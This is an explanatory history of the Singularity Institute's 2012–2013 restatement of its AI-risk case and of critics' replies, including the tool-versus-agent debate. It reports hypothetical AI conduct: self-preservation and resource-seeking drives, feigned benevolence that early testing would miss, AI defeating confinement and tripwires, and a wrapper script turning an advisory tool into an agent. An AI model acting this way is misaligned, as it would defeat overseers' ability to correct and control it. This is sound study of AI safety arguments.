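# How the Singularity Institute restated its case for AI risk in answer to outside critics, 2012–2013

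## What was the Singularity Institute, and who asked it to write its argument down?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that studied the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, cofounded it in 2000, and in January 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The magazine Reason (2007), reporting on a conference the Institute had convened, said its chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. The Institute pursued this goal because it believed that such a machine would probably end human life unless its makers took special care over the machine's goals.

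In 2012 and 2013 the Institute's researchers set out their reasons for that belief in three main texts: "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and "Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications". By then outsiders, including some friends of the Institute, had been complaining for about two years that they could not find the reasons in any one place.

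### Four terms

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described in 1965 what he called an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two of the Institute's researchers, define it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Suppose a program becomes as good at designing AI as the team that wrote it. It designs a successor that is slightly better at the job. The successor finds improvements that the program missed and designs a better system still. The process continues as long as each version can find a worthwhile change.

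"Fairly rapidly" could mean anything from days to decades. A hard takeoff, nicknamed "foom", is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to respond to. For example, a program might be about as able as a junior researcher on Friday and outdo every laboratory in the world by Monday. If the same improvement took thirty years, legislators would have time to pass laws and engineers could fix problems in the early versions.

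A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and an agent with such a rule picks the action it expects to score highest. A delivery robot, for example, might earn one point for each parcel and nothing for anything else. If it can deliver 40 parcels a day by driving around a flowerbed and 42 by driving across it, it will drive across, because damaging the flowers doesn't affect its score. Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, compared the danger from AI to what people did to forests, which they paved over because they had other uses for the land, not because they hated trees.

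Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it changes itself. A Friendly version of the delivery robot would need a score that accounts for flowerbeds and everything else people would mind losing. It would also have to keep that score unchanged whenever it rewrote its software to deliver faster.

### Where the argument stood in 2010

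By then Yudkowsky had written a great deal, mostly for blogs. His best-known work was the Sequences, a long series of essays on *Less Wrong*, a community blog about reasoning well. The material on AI was scattered among essays on probability, bias and the philosophy of science. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* says that he never attended college and that his writing has the arrogance of the autodidact. He had no academic career that depended on journal papers, and he wrote few of them.

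In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson also debated whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. They argued in a long series of blog posts, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. The Institute later collected the debate in a book under Hanson's and Yudkowsky's names. With later additions, including Kaj Sotala's summary of the disagreement, it runs to more than 700 pages. The debate dealt mainly with how fast AIs would improve, so a reader could agree with everything Yudkowsky said about speed and still want to know why the resulting machine would do harm.

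Only a few pieces were more formal. Yudkowsky's 38-page chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in an Oxford University Press volume in 2008. The same year, Steve Omohundro, an outside researcher whose work the Institute often cited, published "The Basic AI Drives", on the goals an advanced AI would be likely to acquire. A newcomer could assemble the case from these, the Sequences and the debate, but no single text listed the premises and showed how they led to the conclusion.

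Part of the explanation is that the Institute had concentrated on building a movement. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, wrote that it had done so because, until very recently, it had neither the money nor the community interest to form a research team. Essays that win over curious readers suited that purpose, but they were much less useful to a sceptic who wanted to know exactly which claim to dispute.

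### The requests

GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, published its doubts first. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post of 29 June, Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. His knowledge at that point came from reading *Less Wrong* and its sister blog *Overcoming Bias* and from talking to the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. In a comment that August, he added that most of the arguments he heard for concentrating on threats to human survival sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people carrying it out. He was asking for premises that evidence could count against, so an orderly list of premises would not have satisfied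 him.

Four months later Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with long ties to the Institute, made the request in its bluntest form. He had held the title of Director of Research there while the Institute and his company, Novamente, jointly funded his open-source AI project OpenCog, and he was still an advisor. Comments on a post about his project prompted him to write. People influenced by the Institute had told him that building such a system without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everybody. Goertzel (2010) replied on 29 October, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the claim. He asked readers to send him a link if one existed and promised to revise his post if they did.

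Goertzel knew of no text that set out the argument, so he wrote it out himself in four premises. He warned that he was quoting no particular thinker, and then rejected most of what he had written. He could not be sure that he was disagreeing with anything the Institute held, and its defenders could always answer that he had the premises wrong. The central demand, for "provably" safe AI, was also unclear. Goertzel pointed out that people who made it rarely explained what the proof would rest on, although any proof about a real machine needs assumptions about the physical world. Many researchers, including Goertzel, hold unusual views, but few tell an entire field that its success would kill everyone, so he had a fair point that the Institute owed the field an argument.

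Goertzel's supporting evidence was weaker. He listed Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as well-informed people who knew the Institute's view and did not accept it. Within about three months, Bostrom and Anna Salamon had put their names to a document warning that a sufficiently powerful AI would be likely to rearrange the world until it could no longer support human life, unless its designers took care to prevent this. The document did not demand a proof of safety, so Goertzel may have been technically right about Bostrom, but it was much closer to the Institute's position than his list implied.

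Readers sympathetic to the Institute wanted the same thing. The *Less Wrong* thread about Goertzel's post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), links to an item of 1 November titled "What I would like the SIAI to publish" (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation at the time).

### An academic version

Also in 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers showed what an explicit version could look like. He had come to the subject partly through the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, and his paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" turned Good's old idea into an argument with numbered lines:

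1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a person, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon after be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon after be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified every line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

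With the argument in this form, anyone who doubts the conclusion has to say which line fails. Critics who expect each gain in intelligence to be harder to achieve than the last will dispute line 3, while those who accept that intelligence will keep rising but expect it to take a very long time will dispute the words "soon after". Chalmers could then defend each line separately, and philosophers responded in kind in a 2012 special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

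The argument gave the Institute only half of what it needed. Line 4 is the claim that vastly superhuman machines will exist, and it doesn't address whether they will harm anyone. Chalmers discussed their values separately, outside the numbered argument. Goertzel's complaint was about the missing half, the step from a very capable machine to human extinction.

### A plan, a new director and a long critique

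The document Bostrom signed was a January 2011 extended abstract for an academic volume on the singularity. Salamon and Bostrom promised to sketch what assumptions might make an intelligence explosion plausible, what empirical evidence supported those assumptions, and why it mattered. This was close to what the critics of 2010 had asked for, but it is harder to tell whether they prompted it. The abstract cites Chalmers's paper but not Goertzel's post, so Chalmers's influence is documented, while Goertzel's is a guess based on timing.

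Karnofsky continued his questioning in a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Institute, in May 2011, which GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn said he wanted to see research on safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected. He granted that nobody could yet judge the value of such tools, because nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

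Luke Muehlhauser joined the Institute as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became Executive Director. He also replaced Bostrom as Salamon's co-author on the planned paper. From the start he engaged critics in writing. On 13 January 2012 he began an exchange of letters with Goertzel, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), by listing the points on which they agreed. The paper with Salamon was in preprint by 31 March.

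Karnofsky's full critique came in May 2012. He too had to begin by writing out the Institute's argument for it, in six steps, because he knew of no summary more concise than one page on its website. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, then raised three numbered objections:

1. An AI that maximises a utility function which its makers believe to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous, because a small mistake anywhere in an untested theory could be fatal.
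2. The Institute neglects the difference between an "agent", which acts on its own calculations, and a "tool", which displays them for people to use or ignore.
3. The Institute's scenario needs many separate things to come true together, and is therefore much less likely than it looks.

The rest of the post, on whether the Institute deserved donations, was harsher still. But Karnofsky did not think he had refuted the Institute's arguments, because he found them too vague to refute. He could think of many possible answers to each of his objections, and he could not tell which ones the Institute would defend. People had referred him to the new paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon as the clearest statement of the basics, but he reported that it assumed what he disputed, that an advanced AI would be an agent.

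### What Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser had read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top of the post. Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He counted the complaint about the Institute's past competence as an organisation among the correct ones, and the one about tools among those the Institute had failed to answer. He therefore conceded no premise of the argument about AI, but he granted that a fair-minded reader who had gone through nearly everything the Institute had published could not have found the answers there. Goertzel had said the same eighteen months before.

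In his full reply, Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague and named six documents he had written to clarify them, including the paper with Salamon. He wrote that setting out hundreds of arguments and answers precisely took resources, and that Bostrom's forthcoming book on machine superintelligence would "barely scratch the surface" of what researchers at the Institute and in Oxford had worked out in conversation. Much of the case therefore existed only in conversations among people who already agreed, where outsiders could not check it. One commenter under the reply complained that Muehlhauser had said at least ten times that there was more information elsewhere, in conversations, in people's heads or in texts yet to be written.

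Yudkowsky was less apologetic. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he objected that every critic has a favourite solution and thinks the Institute negligent for not having discussed it. Kurzweil's was to merge people with machines, Goertzel had another, and none of the leading AI researchers he listed had settled on Karnofsky's, tool AI. He was right that no organisation can rebut every proposal in advance, but that answers only the complaint about tool AI. Goertzel had asked for the Institute's own premises, which it could have written down without anticipating objections.

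By the summer of 2012, the Institute was presenting itself as having returned to research. In its July newsletter, it told supporters that several papers were in progress and that Yudkowsky, after a long hiatus from AI research, was planning a series on open problems in Friendly AI (MIRI, 2012).

### The order of the texts

The dates settle which texts could have answered which critics.

| Date | Text | Whom it could answer |
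|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2012 | Preprint of "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Muehlhauser and Salamon | Hanson, Goertzel and GiveWell's doubts of 2010, but not Karnofsky's critique of May 2012 |
| June 2012 | Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI | Karnofsky, on his objection about tools |
| July 2012 | Muehlhauser's general reply | Karnofsky, on all three objections and on the Institute as a charity |
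| 29 April 2013 | "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report by Yudkowsky | Any of them, and Hanson in particular |
| 5 May 2013 | "Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications", a blog post by Yudkowsky | Any of them |

Only the two replies of 2012 name the person they answer. Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words that the Institute officially authorised as its response. Muehlhauser submitted these two replies and a long comment on organisational improvements, 13,940 words in all. The 2013 report continues the argument about speed from the 2008 debate, and the Institute printed both in the same volume, so Hanson is the person it most naturally answers. The blog post published six days later comes closest to what Goertzel had asked for in October 2010, a short list of the Institute's claims in its own words.

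## What did "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" argue in 2012?

Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), collected essays for and against the idea that machines will soon outstrip people, and they put Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper at the head of the part on AI. The editors hoped to move the subject away from the wilder speculation on blogs and into scholarship. The Institute needed the same thing. The paper runs to eighteen pages before its references and defends three claims:

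1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

The chapter gives numbers only for its claim about 2100. Muehlhauser and Salamon meant it as a brief review for newcomers and for specialists in one of the relevant fields, so much of its support consists of bare citations, which readers often have to look up to find the evidence.

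"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" begins by saying that its argument does not require Moore's law (the long-standing trend for chips to hold ever more components) to continue, or machines to be conscious. It also avoids telling a detailed story about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. Instead, it looks for outcomes that many different paths lead to, such as the evolution of eyes, and argues that an intelligence explosion is one of these. That is a fair defence of the explosion itself, but the paper's three claims still form a chain. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. That would be plenty to worry about, but the paper does not calculate a combined probability.

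"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" defines "AI" as a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence in virtually every domain of interest. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, does not qualify, since it would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science. The paper defines "intelligence" as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is an agent's ability to push the world towards what it prefers, across many kinds of task. If two AIs achieve the same results but one needs ten times as much computing, the other is more intelligent.

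This definition avoids objections about consciousness and human likeness, but it also implies that an AI could not become more intelligent merely by adding hardware. A *Less Wrong* reader noticed this when Muehlhauser asked for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. Bacteria might even count as more intelligent than people, because they accomplish little but use almost no resources. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" acknowledges in a footnote that more computing gives a machine more optimization power, not more intelligence. This doesn't undermine the argument, because the danger depends on optimization power, but it makes "intelligence explosion" a loose name for part of what the paper describes.

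### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon begin by admitting that people forecast badly. They cite studies in which nearly everyone except weather forecasters and successful professional gamblers gives inaccurate probabilities, usually with too much confidence. They also cite the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They warn readers that a gut feeling about when AI will arrive is probably wrong. But they argue that everyone has to take some view, since a donor who declines to fund safety research is already acting as if AI were far off.

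"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" then reviews the methods for predicting when AI will arrive and finds fault with nearly all of them. Panels of experts have a poor record at long range, although the paper notes that few or no experts expected AI within five years and many expected it by 2050 or 2100. Hardware trends can suggest when computers will be fast enough, but not when anyone will know how to write the software. Tracking how machines catch up with people skill by skill doesn't help much either. For example, extrapolating from an infant's progress in calculus might lead someone to conclude that the child would learn it in the year 3000.

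Hardware trends are more useful for predicting whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a brain's structure detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. Engineers wouldn't have to design the software, because it already evolved in the brain. They would need somewhat better microscopes, automated scanning, a way to infer what neurons do from how they look, and larger computers.

One method is to imagine that someone has tossed a coin every year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, an early landmark in AI research, and that the coin has a fixed but unknown probability *p* of coming up "AI". By 2012 the coin had failed 56 times in a row, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^56. That is about 0.3% if *p* is 10% and about 57% if *p* is 1%. Half a century of failure is therefore strong evidence that AI will not arrive next year, but it barely helps distinguish an arrival in two hundred years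 from one in two million.

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" cites Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of success after repeated failures, but does not print the forecast it gives. If all values of *p* are equally likely beforehand, then after *n* failures the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With 56 failures and 88 years to go, the chance of success by 2100 is 61%. Counting from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence gives 58%, and counting from the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in 2008, gives 95%. The paper warns that the starting date matters and offers the model only as a first estimate to be corrected with other evidence.

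The other evidence consists of two lists. Progress could slow if Moore's law ends, if the easy discoveries run out, if society collapses, or if people decide that they would rather not create their own successors. It could quicken through:

- cheaper hardware
- better algorithms
- larger datasets
- ideas from psychology and neuroscience
- the growth of science worldwide
- demand for machines that replace workers
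- a race to build AI first

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" illustrates progress in algorithms with two chess programs. In 1997 Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at Garry Kasparov's level, and in 2003 Deep Junior needed a hundredth of that. The paper's remark about data has aged best. It observes that the greatest leaps in speech recognition and translation came from huge collections of human examples, and the language models of the 2020s learned from far larger ones. But the paper never weighs one list against the other, so a reader cannot derive a probability from them.

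The printed chapter also relies on two theoretical designs. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but a cut-down version had learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Muehlhauser and Salamon quote both men at length on why their designs matter, and count the designs among the "difficult AI breakthroughs" that make AI this century plausible.

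This is weak support. Hutter and Schmidhuber usefully showed that researchers can define an ideal agent precisely, but an ideal that nobody can compute is little evidence of when somebody will build a practical one. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" admits in a footnote that creating AI probably takes more than finding versions of AIXI that a computer can run. MIRI's later version of the chapter leaves the passage out.

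"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" concludes that nobody should be 90% confident that AI will arrive in the coming century, or 90% confident that it won't. It concedes that this is not a scientific claim, because technological forecasting is not advanced enough for one, but presents it as reasonable. One reader of the draft, who had never read an article about AI before, could not see how the conclusion followed from the material before it. Another asked for a full probability distribution. Muehlhauser thanked the first reader, but the inference is not much clearer in the printed chapter, which also has no distribution. The chapter gives good reasons for avoiding extreme confidence, but no reason to prefer an estimate of 70% to one of 15%.

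### From human level to far beyond it

Muehlhauser and Salamon think it unlikely that people are close to the highest possible intelligence. They think people are more likely just the first creatures of their kind that happened to evolve, and computers already beat people easily at arithmetic and chess. They then list seven advantages a digital mind would have over a biological one.

| Advantage | How it would work | Support in the chapter |
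|---|---|---|
| More computing | A brain has to fit in a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse | Brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.35 in people |
| Speed | Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or less, while software can move to faster hardware | Measurements of nerve fibres |
| Longer chains of steps | Neurons fire too slowly for any rapid thought to take more than about 100 steps in a row | Many known algorithms use far less computing in sequence than in parallel |
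| Copying | One trained AI becomes as many as the hardware can hold | The pharmacy chain CVS can copy an improved ordering system to over 4,000 shops |
| Editing | Programmers can change one part of a mind and test the result exactly | Magnetic stimulation of part of the brain can improve working memory |
| Shared goals | Copies with the same goals avoid many of the problems people have in working together | A person whose salary rises a hundredfold cannot buy a hundred times the working hours |
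| Rationality | Programmers could write a mind that finds the best plan and sticks to it | Behavioural studies of how far people fall short of this |

Copying and speed matter most to the argument because they need no new discovery. Suppose a laboratory has a program that does the work of one good researcher. If it can run 10,000 copies at ten times human speed, it has the equivalent of 100,000 researchers who work without rest. Readers of the draft doubted that the copies would be worth that much. One wrote that a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics, and copies that searched the literature together would keep following up the same references. These are good reasons to lower the estimate of 100,000, but hardly reasons to think the copies would be worth no more than one researcher.

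The evidence about brain size is the weakest on the list. A correlation of 0.35 between brain size and IQ means that differences in size are associated with about 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation comes from brains that all share one design, so it provides little evidence about a warehouse full of computers. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" concedes that such a machine would need different algorithms to use the space.

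To explain why an AI would use these advantages, Muehlhauser and Salamon rely on Omohundro and Bostrom, who argued that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent and acquire resources. Greater intelligence would help it make better decisions and so achieve more of whatever it wants. Once people have built an AI that designs AI better than they do, this motive for self-improvement could set off the explosion. The AI could rewrite its own code or write a separate successor, or several AIs could design the next generation together.

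"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" explains in a footnote, with credit to Hanson, why the last stretch of automation might matter most. If machines do their share of the design work in almost no time, the speed of design depends on how much work is left to people. With 50% of the work automated, design goes twice as fast, and at 51% it goes 2.04 times as fast. Going from 98% to 99% halves the work left to people, so design goes from 50 times as fast to 100 times. At 100%, human work no longer limits the speed. The footnote does not discuss experiments and chip factories, which would still take time.

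"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" also answers a technical objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He had argued that no method of improving programs can keep producing better ones without limit if some problems are as hard for computers as most theorists believe (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). The paper replies that his argument requires the improved programs to solve ever larger cases of a class of hard problems efficiently, whereas an intelligence explosion requires only that programs vastly outperform people. This reply succeeds against McDermott's objection, since people can't solve those problems efficiently either.

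The argument has a larger gap. When Muehlhauser and Salamon discuss how long people will take to build AI, they allow that each discovery may be harder than the last. They don't apply this concern to what the AI does next, although a machine would face the same increasingly difficult problems. The chapter therefore gives reasons to think digital minds could do far more research than people, but only asserts that the research would keep producing improvements. Yudkowsky took up the question of whether the machine's greater ability would outweigh the greater difficulty in 2013.

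### What would go wrong, and what to do about it

Muehlhauser and Salamon rely mostly on other people's work for the third claim. They cite Bostrom for the view that an agent can apply intelligence to any goal and that becoming more intelligent will not change its goals. An AI that wants resources and has no regard for people might destroy them incidentally, and people could no more negotiate with it than chimpanzees can negotiate with people now. Muehlhauser and Salamon also cite other papers, one of them in the same volume, for the view that human values are complex and fragile, so writing them into a machine may be extraordinarily hard.

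"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" varies in how strongly it states its conclusion. It first says that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could" destroy what people value. Later it says that the goals shared by most advanced AIs suggest human extinction as the default outcome, and later still that self-improving AI "may be detrimental by default". It never defines a controlled explosion, but from the context, this seems to be one in which the AI has goals that people would endorse before it grows too powerful to correct.

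Muehlhauser and Salamon consider several safety measures and find all but one inadequate. Physical confinement, deterrence and tripwires would pit human intelligence against a much greater one. An AI that only answered questions would have its own dangers, and even if it were safe, a less careful team might soon build another kind. Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI", a global system that would hold off the singularity while people worked out what kind they wanted. Muehlhauser and Salamon suspect that this would be "FAI-complete", meaning that its makers would first have to solve all the problems of Friendly AI. They may be right, but they offer little argument for it.

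Their case for the benefits is also thin. They write that curing cancer is ultimately a problem of being smart enough to work out how. That leaves out the years of clinical trials, which a smarter researcher could design better but not skip.

Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend "differential intellectual progress", making sure that work on AI safety advances faster than work on AI capability. The safety work includes unsolved questions in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and in the theory of value. Their recommendation extends an earlier proposal by Bostrom to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A reader of the draft objected that a country or group that gave up dangerous technologies alone would hand the lead to others, and that a worldwide agreement might not come in time. Muehlhauser and Salamon had reason to address the objection, because they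 had described a possible arms race over AI, but in the published version they still do not say who would hold capability research back, or how.

### From the abstract to the printed chapter

The extended abstract of January 2011 made a different argument. Salamon and Bostrom opened it with earlier accelerations in growth and gave one sentence to the date of human-level AI. They estimated that in early prehistory, human infrastructure took about a million years to grow enough to sustain another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and the modern world economy does it every ninety minutes. They used these figures to argue that today's pace of innovation is not fixed, but did not claim that AI would continue the trend. The chapter replaces this history with a long discussion of forecasting.

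The chapter is also more cautious about speed. Salamon and Bostrom thought that most scenarios involved a fairly rapid takeoff, with relatively few but not negligible exceptions. Muehlhauser and Salamon mention "significant debate" over how fast and how local the process would be, but decline to enter it. A critic who expected a slow and widely shared explosion could therefore accept the second claim as it stands.

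Shortening one argument seriously weakened the chapter. Salamon and Bostrom had given two reasons to expect advanced AIs to act to maximise some utility function. People already build systems that predict the outcomes of actions and choose the best, because such systems are useful, and a system that pursues some goal will tend to build more powerful systems that pursue it too. The chapter reduces these reasons to a footnote that credits the idea to Omohundro. In May 2012 Karnofsky complained that the paper assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, a step for which Salamon had offered reasons a year earlier. The chapter also omits her and Bostrom's warning that a weak AI with bad goals might pretend to be benevolent, which would have helped to explain why testing an AI early on might not expose the problem.

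Muehlhauser revised the text in public, under the username lukeprog. He introduced the project on 13 November in *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog 2011). A reader complained that "explosion" can't be used as a mass noun, but Muehlhauser kept it in the title. On 3 December he published part of a new version in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog 2011), and this time he adopted two suggestions from a commenter called gwern. The draft compared AI research to a man digging a ditch who is joined by twenty more diggers, all on amphetamines. Gwern thought amphetamines unimpressive and suggested backhoes, which the printed chapter uses instead. Gwern also suggested Kryder's law, the trend for disk storage to grow denser, and the chapter includes it.

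Other changes made the argument more careful:

- The draft had experts often doing "little better than chance". A reader of a later version asked what chance could mean when the prediction is a probability, and in print experts do little better than laypeople.
- A reader objected to the suggestion that people have only one attempt at safe AI, since they had already failed many times without disaster. The printed text warns that they "may not get a second chance".
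- Readers found the passage on why uncertainty is no excuse for avoiding prediction confusing, and one of them rewrote it. The authors printed something very close to that reader's version.

lukeprog did not take every correction. One commenter pointed out that existing technology can suggest only a latest date for whole brain emulation, because a breakthrough might bring it sooner. Muehlhauser and Salamon still wrote that its arrival may be more predictable than that of other kinds of AI.

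### Hanson's comment

The editors printed a short comment by Robin Hanson directly after the chapter. Hanson accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that very capable machines may come, and he calls the details of their timing and likelihood mostly irrelevant. He disputes the third claim, denying that the danger has much to do with AI.

Over the long run, Hanson argues, human power has grown, its growth has sped up in a few great jumps, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. As a result, people now live to see descendants who are more powerful than they are and who want different things. To illustrate this, he quotes the chapter's warning about machines with the word "descendants" substituted, and the passage still makes sense. He says parents have always faced this problem and have tried, with modest success, to pass on their values.

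Hanson, an economist, was evidently working from an earlier version, because his quotation does not match the printed chapter. In the version he quotes, people cannot negotiate with the machines because they would have nothing to offer that the machines could not produce more effectively themselves. The printed chapter replaces that reason with the comparison with chimpanzees and dolphins. The change was probably wise, since economists have long taught that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything.

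Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered Hanson's main point in a footnote, because he had said much the same about Chalmers's paper. They wrote that earlier conflicts between generations might wipe out particular peoples, but a conflict with machines could end the human species. Hanson does not address that difference in his comment. Children also share their parents' biology and most of their basic wants, and machines might not, so comparing machines to ordinary descendants leaves out the part of the problem that worried the Institute.

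Hanson's criticism is stronger on whole brain emulation. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" groups emulations with other designs that may have no clear place to write desirable goals. But an emulation would start with the values of the person it copied, and Hanson in effect asks why those values aren't good enough. The chapter's only answer is that such a mind would be difficult to edit.

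Hanson also objects to the remedy. He argues that keeping unwanted values out of the future would require either every AI team to agree to use good values, or the first successful team to use them and then stop everyone else. He calls people who would give up growth for such control "value totalitarians". The label is harsh, but Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe ones, and they did not discuss who would control it or what would happen if its makers were mistaken about its goals. Hanson doubts that the plan is feasible and distrusts the concentration of power it would need, but he accepts that it belongs among the options.

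## Would an AI that only gives advice avoid the danger?

Unlike Hanson, Karnofsky had doubts about the kind of machine that "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" describes. Six weeks after the preprint appeared, he wrote that the Institute had overlooked a kind of AI that works out what to do but leaves people to carry it out.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores several routes for distance and traffic and shows the driver the best one. If she doesn't like it, she can change a setting and get another. Google Maps isn't designed to raise any score of its own, so deceiving her would serve no purpose. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool, and *Tool AI*, an entry in the *Less Wrong* wiki, credits him with the term. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the result.

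Paul Crowley, a *Less Wrong* member, reprinted this part of the critique for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky claimed that practically all existing software can run as a tool. Watson answered questions unaided on television, but it can just as easily list its candidate answers with a score beside each. He concluded that people should expect advanced AI to work the same way, and that such an AI would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

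The Institute already called an AI confined to answering questions an "oracle", but Karnofsky insisted that he meant something else. He had come across two sorts of oracle. One was a hostile agent locked in a box, whose keepers hoped to get answers out of it safely. The other was an agent whose makers had carefully given it the goal of answering helpfully, which he thought might be as hard as making it Friendly. He argued that a tool has no goals of its own, so its makers don't need to confine it or design goals for it. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad answer first, but it would not be trying to deceive anyone.

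Yudkowsky didn't accept the distinction between tools and agents. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he called Karnofsky's machine a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", meaning a program that makes plans and presents them but doesn't rewrite itself. He thought a program able to find superhuman plans would pose most of the same problems as an agent.

### The program in the emails

Karnofsky had written his idea out as a program a year earlier. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, began by telephone and went on by email for six weeks. On 18 May Karnofsky sent a sketch in computer code of what he called the Google Maps AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to work in any field). In words, the program does this:

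1. Read the user's request and turn it into a utility function.
2. Take the next action from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. Predict what would happen if someone took it, using a fixed body of data.
4. Score that outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score is the best so far, store it along with the action.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the list runs out.
7. Report the stored action, with a display of its likely consequences at different times and under different assumptions.

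Suppose a mayor asks an AI that only gives advice how to minimize road deaths. Better crossings might save ten lives a year and lower speed limits thirty, but closing every road would prevent every road death, so in step 7 the AI reports that she should close every road. She sees that this would leave the shops without food, and asks again with an extra condition. An agent would go through the same first six steps, but in step 7 it would carry out the stored action and close the roads.

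The sketch contains a utility function, although Karnofsky says that a tool has none. He meant that the program as a whole has no instruction to increase the score. It uses the mayor's goal to rank a list, prints the top entry and stops.

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which step worried him, since only the prediction in step 3 seemed to need anything beyond what existing people and computers could do. Tallinn also chose step 3, because he feared what a very capable program might do in order to predict. In the phone call he had imagined an oracle turning the planet into computing hardware to work out an answer. Karnofsky replied that comparing several actions means estimating their results without performing them, as people do all the time. He was right about the sketch as written, because its data are fixed and none of its steps involves acquiring a computer. But step 3 is a single line only because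 nobody knew how to write it, and Tallinn complained that it had come to hide every possible problem.

Predicting well may also require new data, and collecting data is an action. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend what data to collect and let people decide. Once part of this review had proved reliable, they could let the program skip that part.

Tallinn's better argument was that someone could turn the tool into an agent by attaching a second program to it. He imagined a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the next message to send over the internet and then sends it. In his example, the goal was to remove as much oxygen as possible from the atmosphere. The tool would still only give advice, and the master program is trivial to write. Karnofsky granted that this was probably, though not definitely, correct. He thought it unlikely to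 matter, comparing it to connecting Google Maps to a car's steering, which was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

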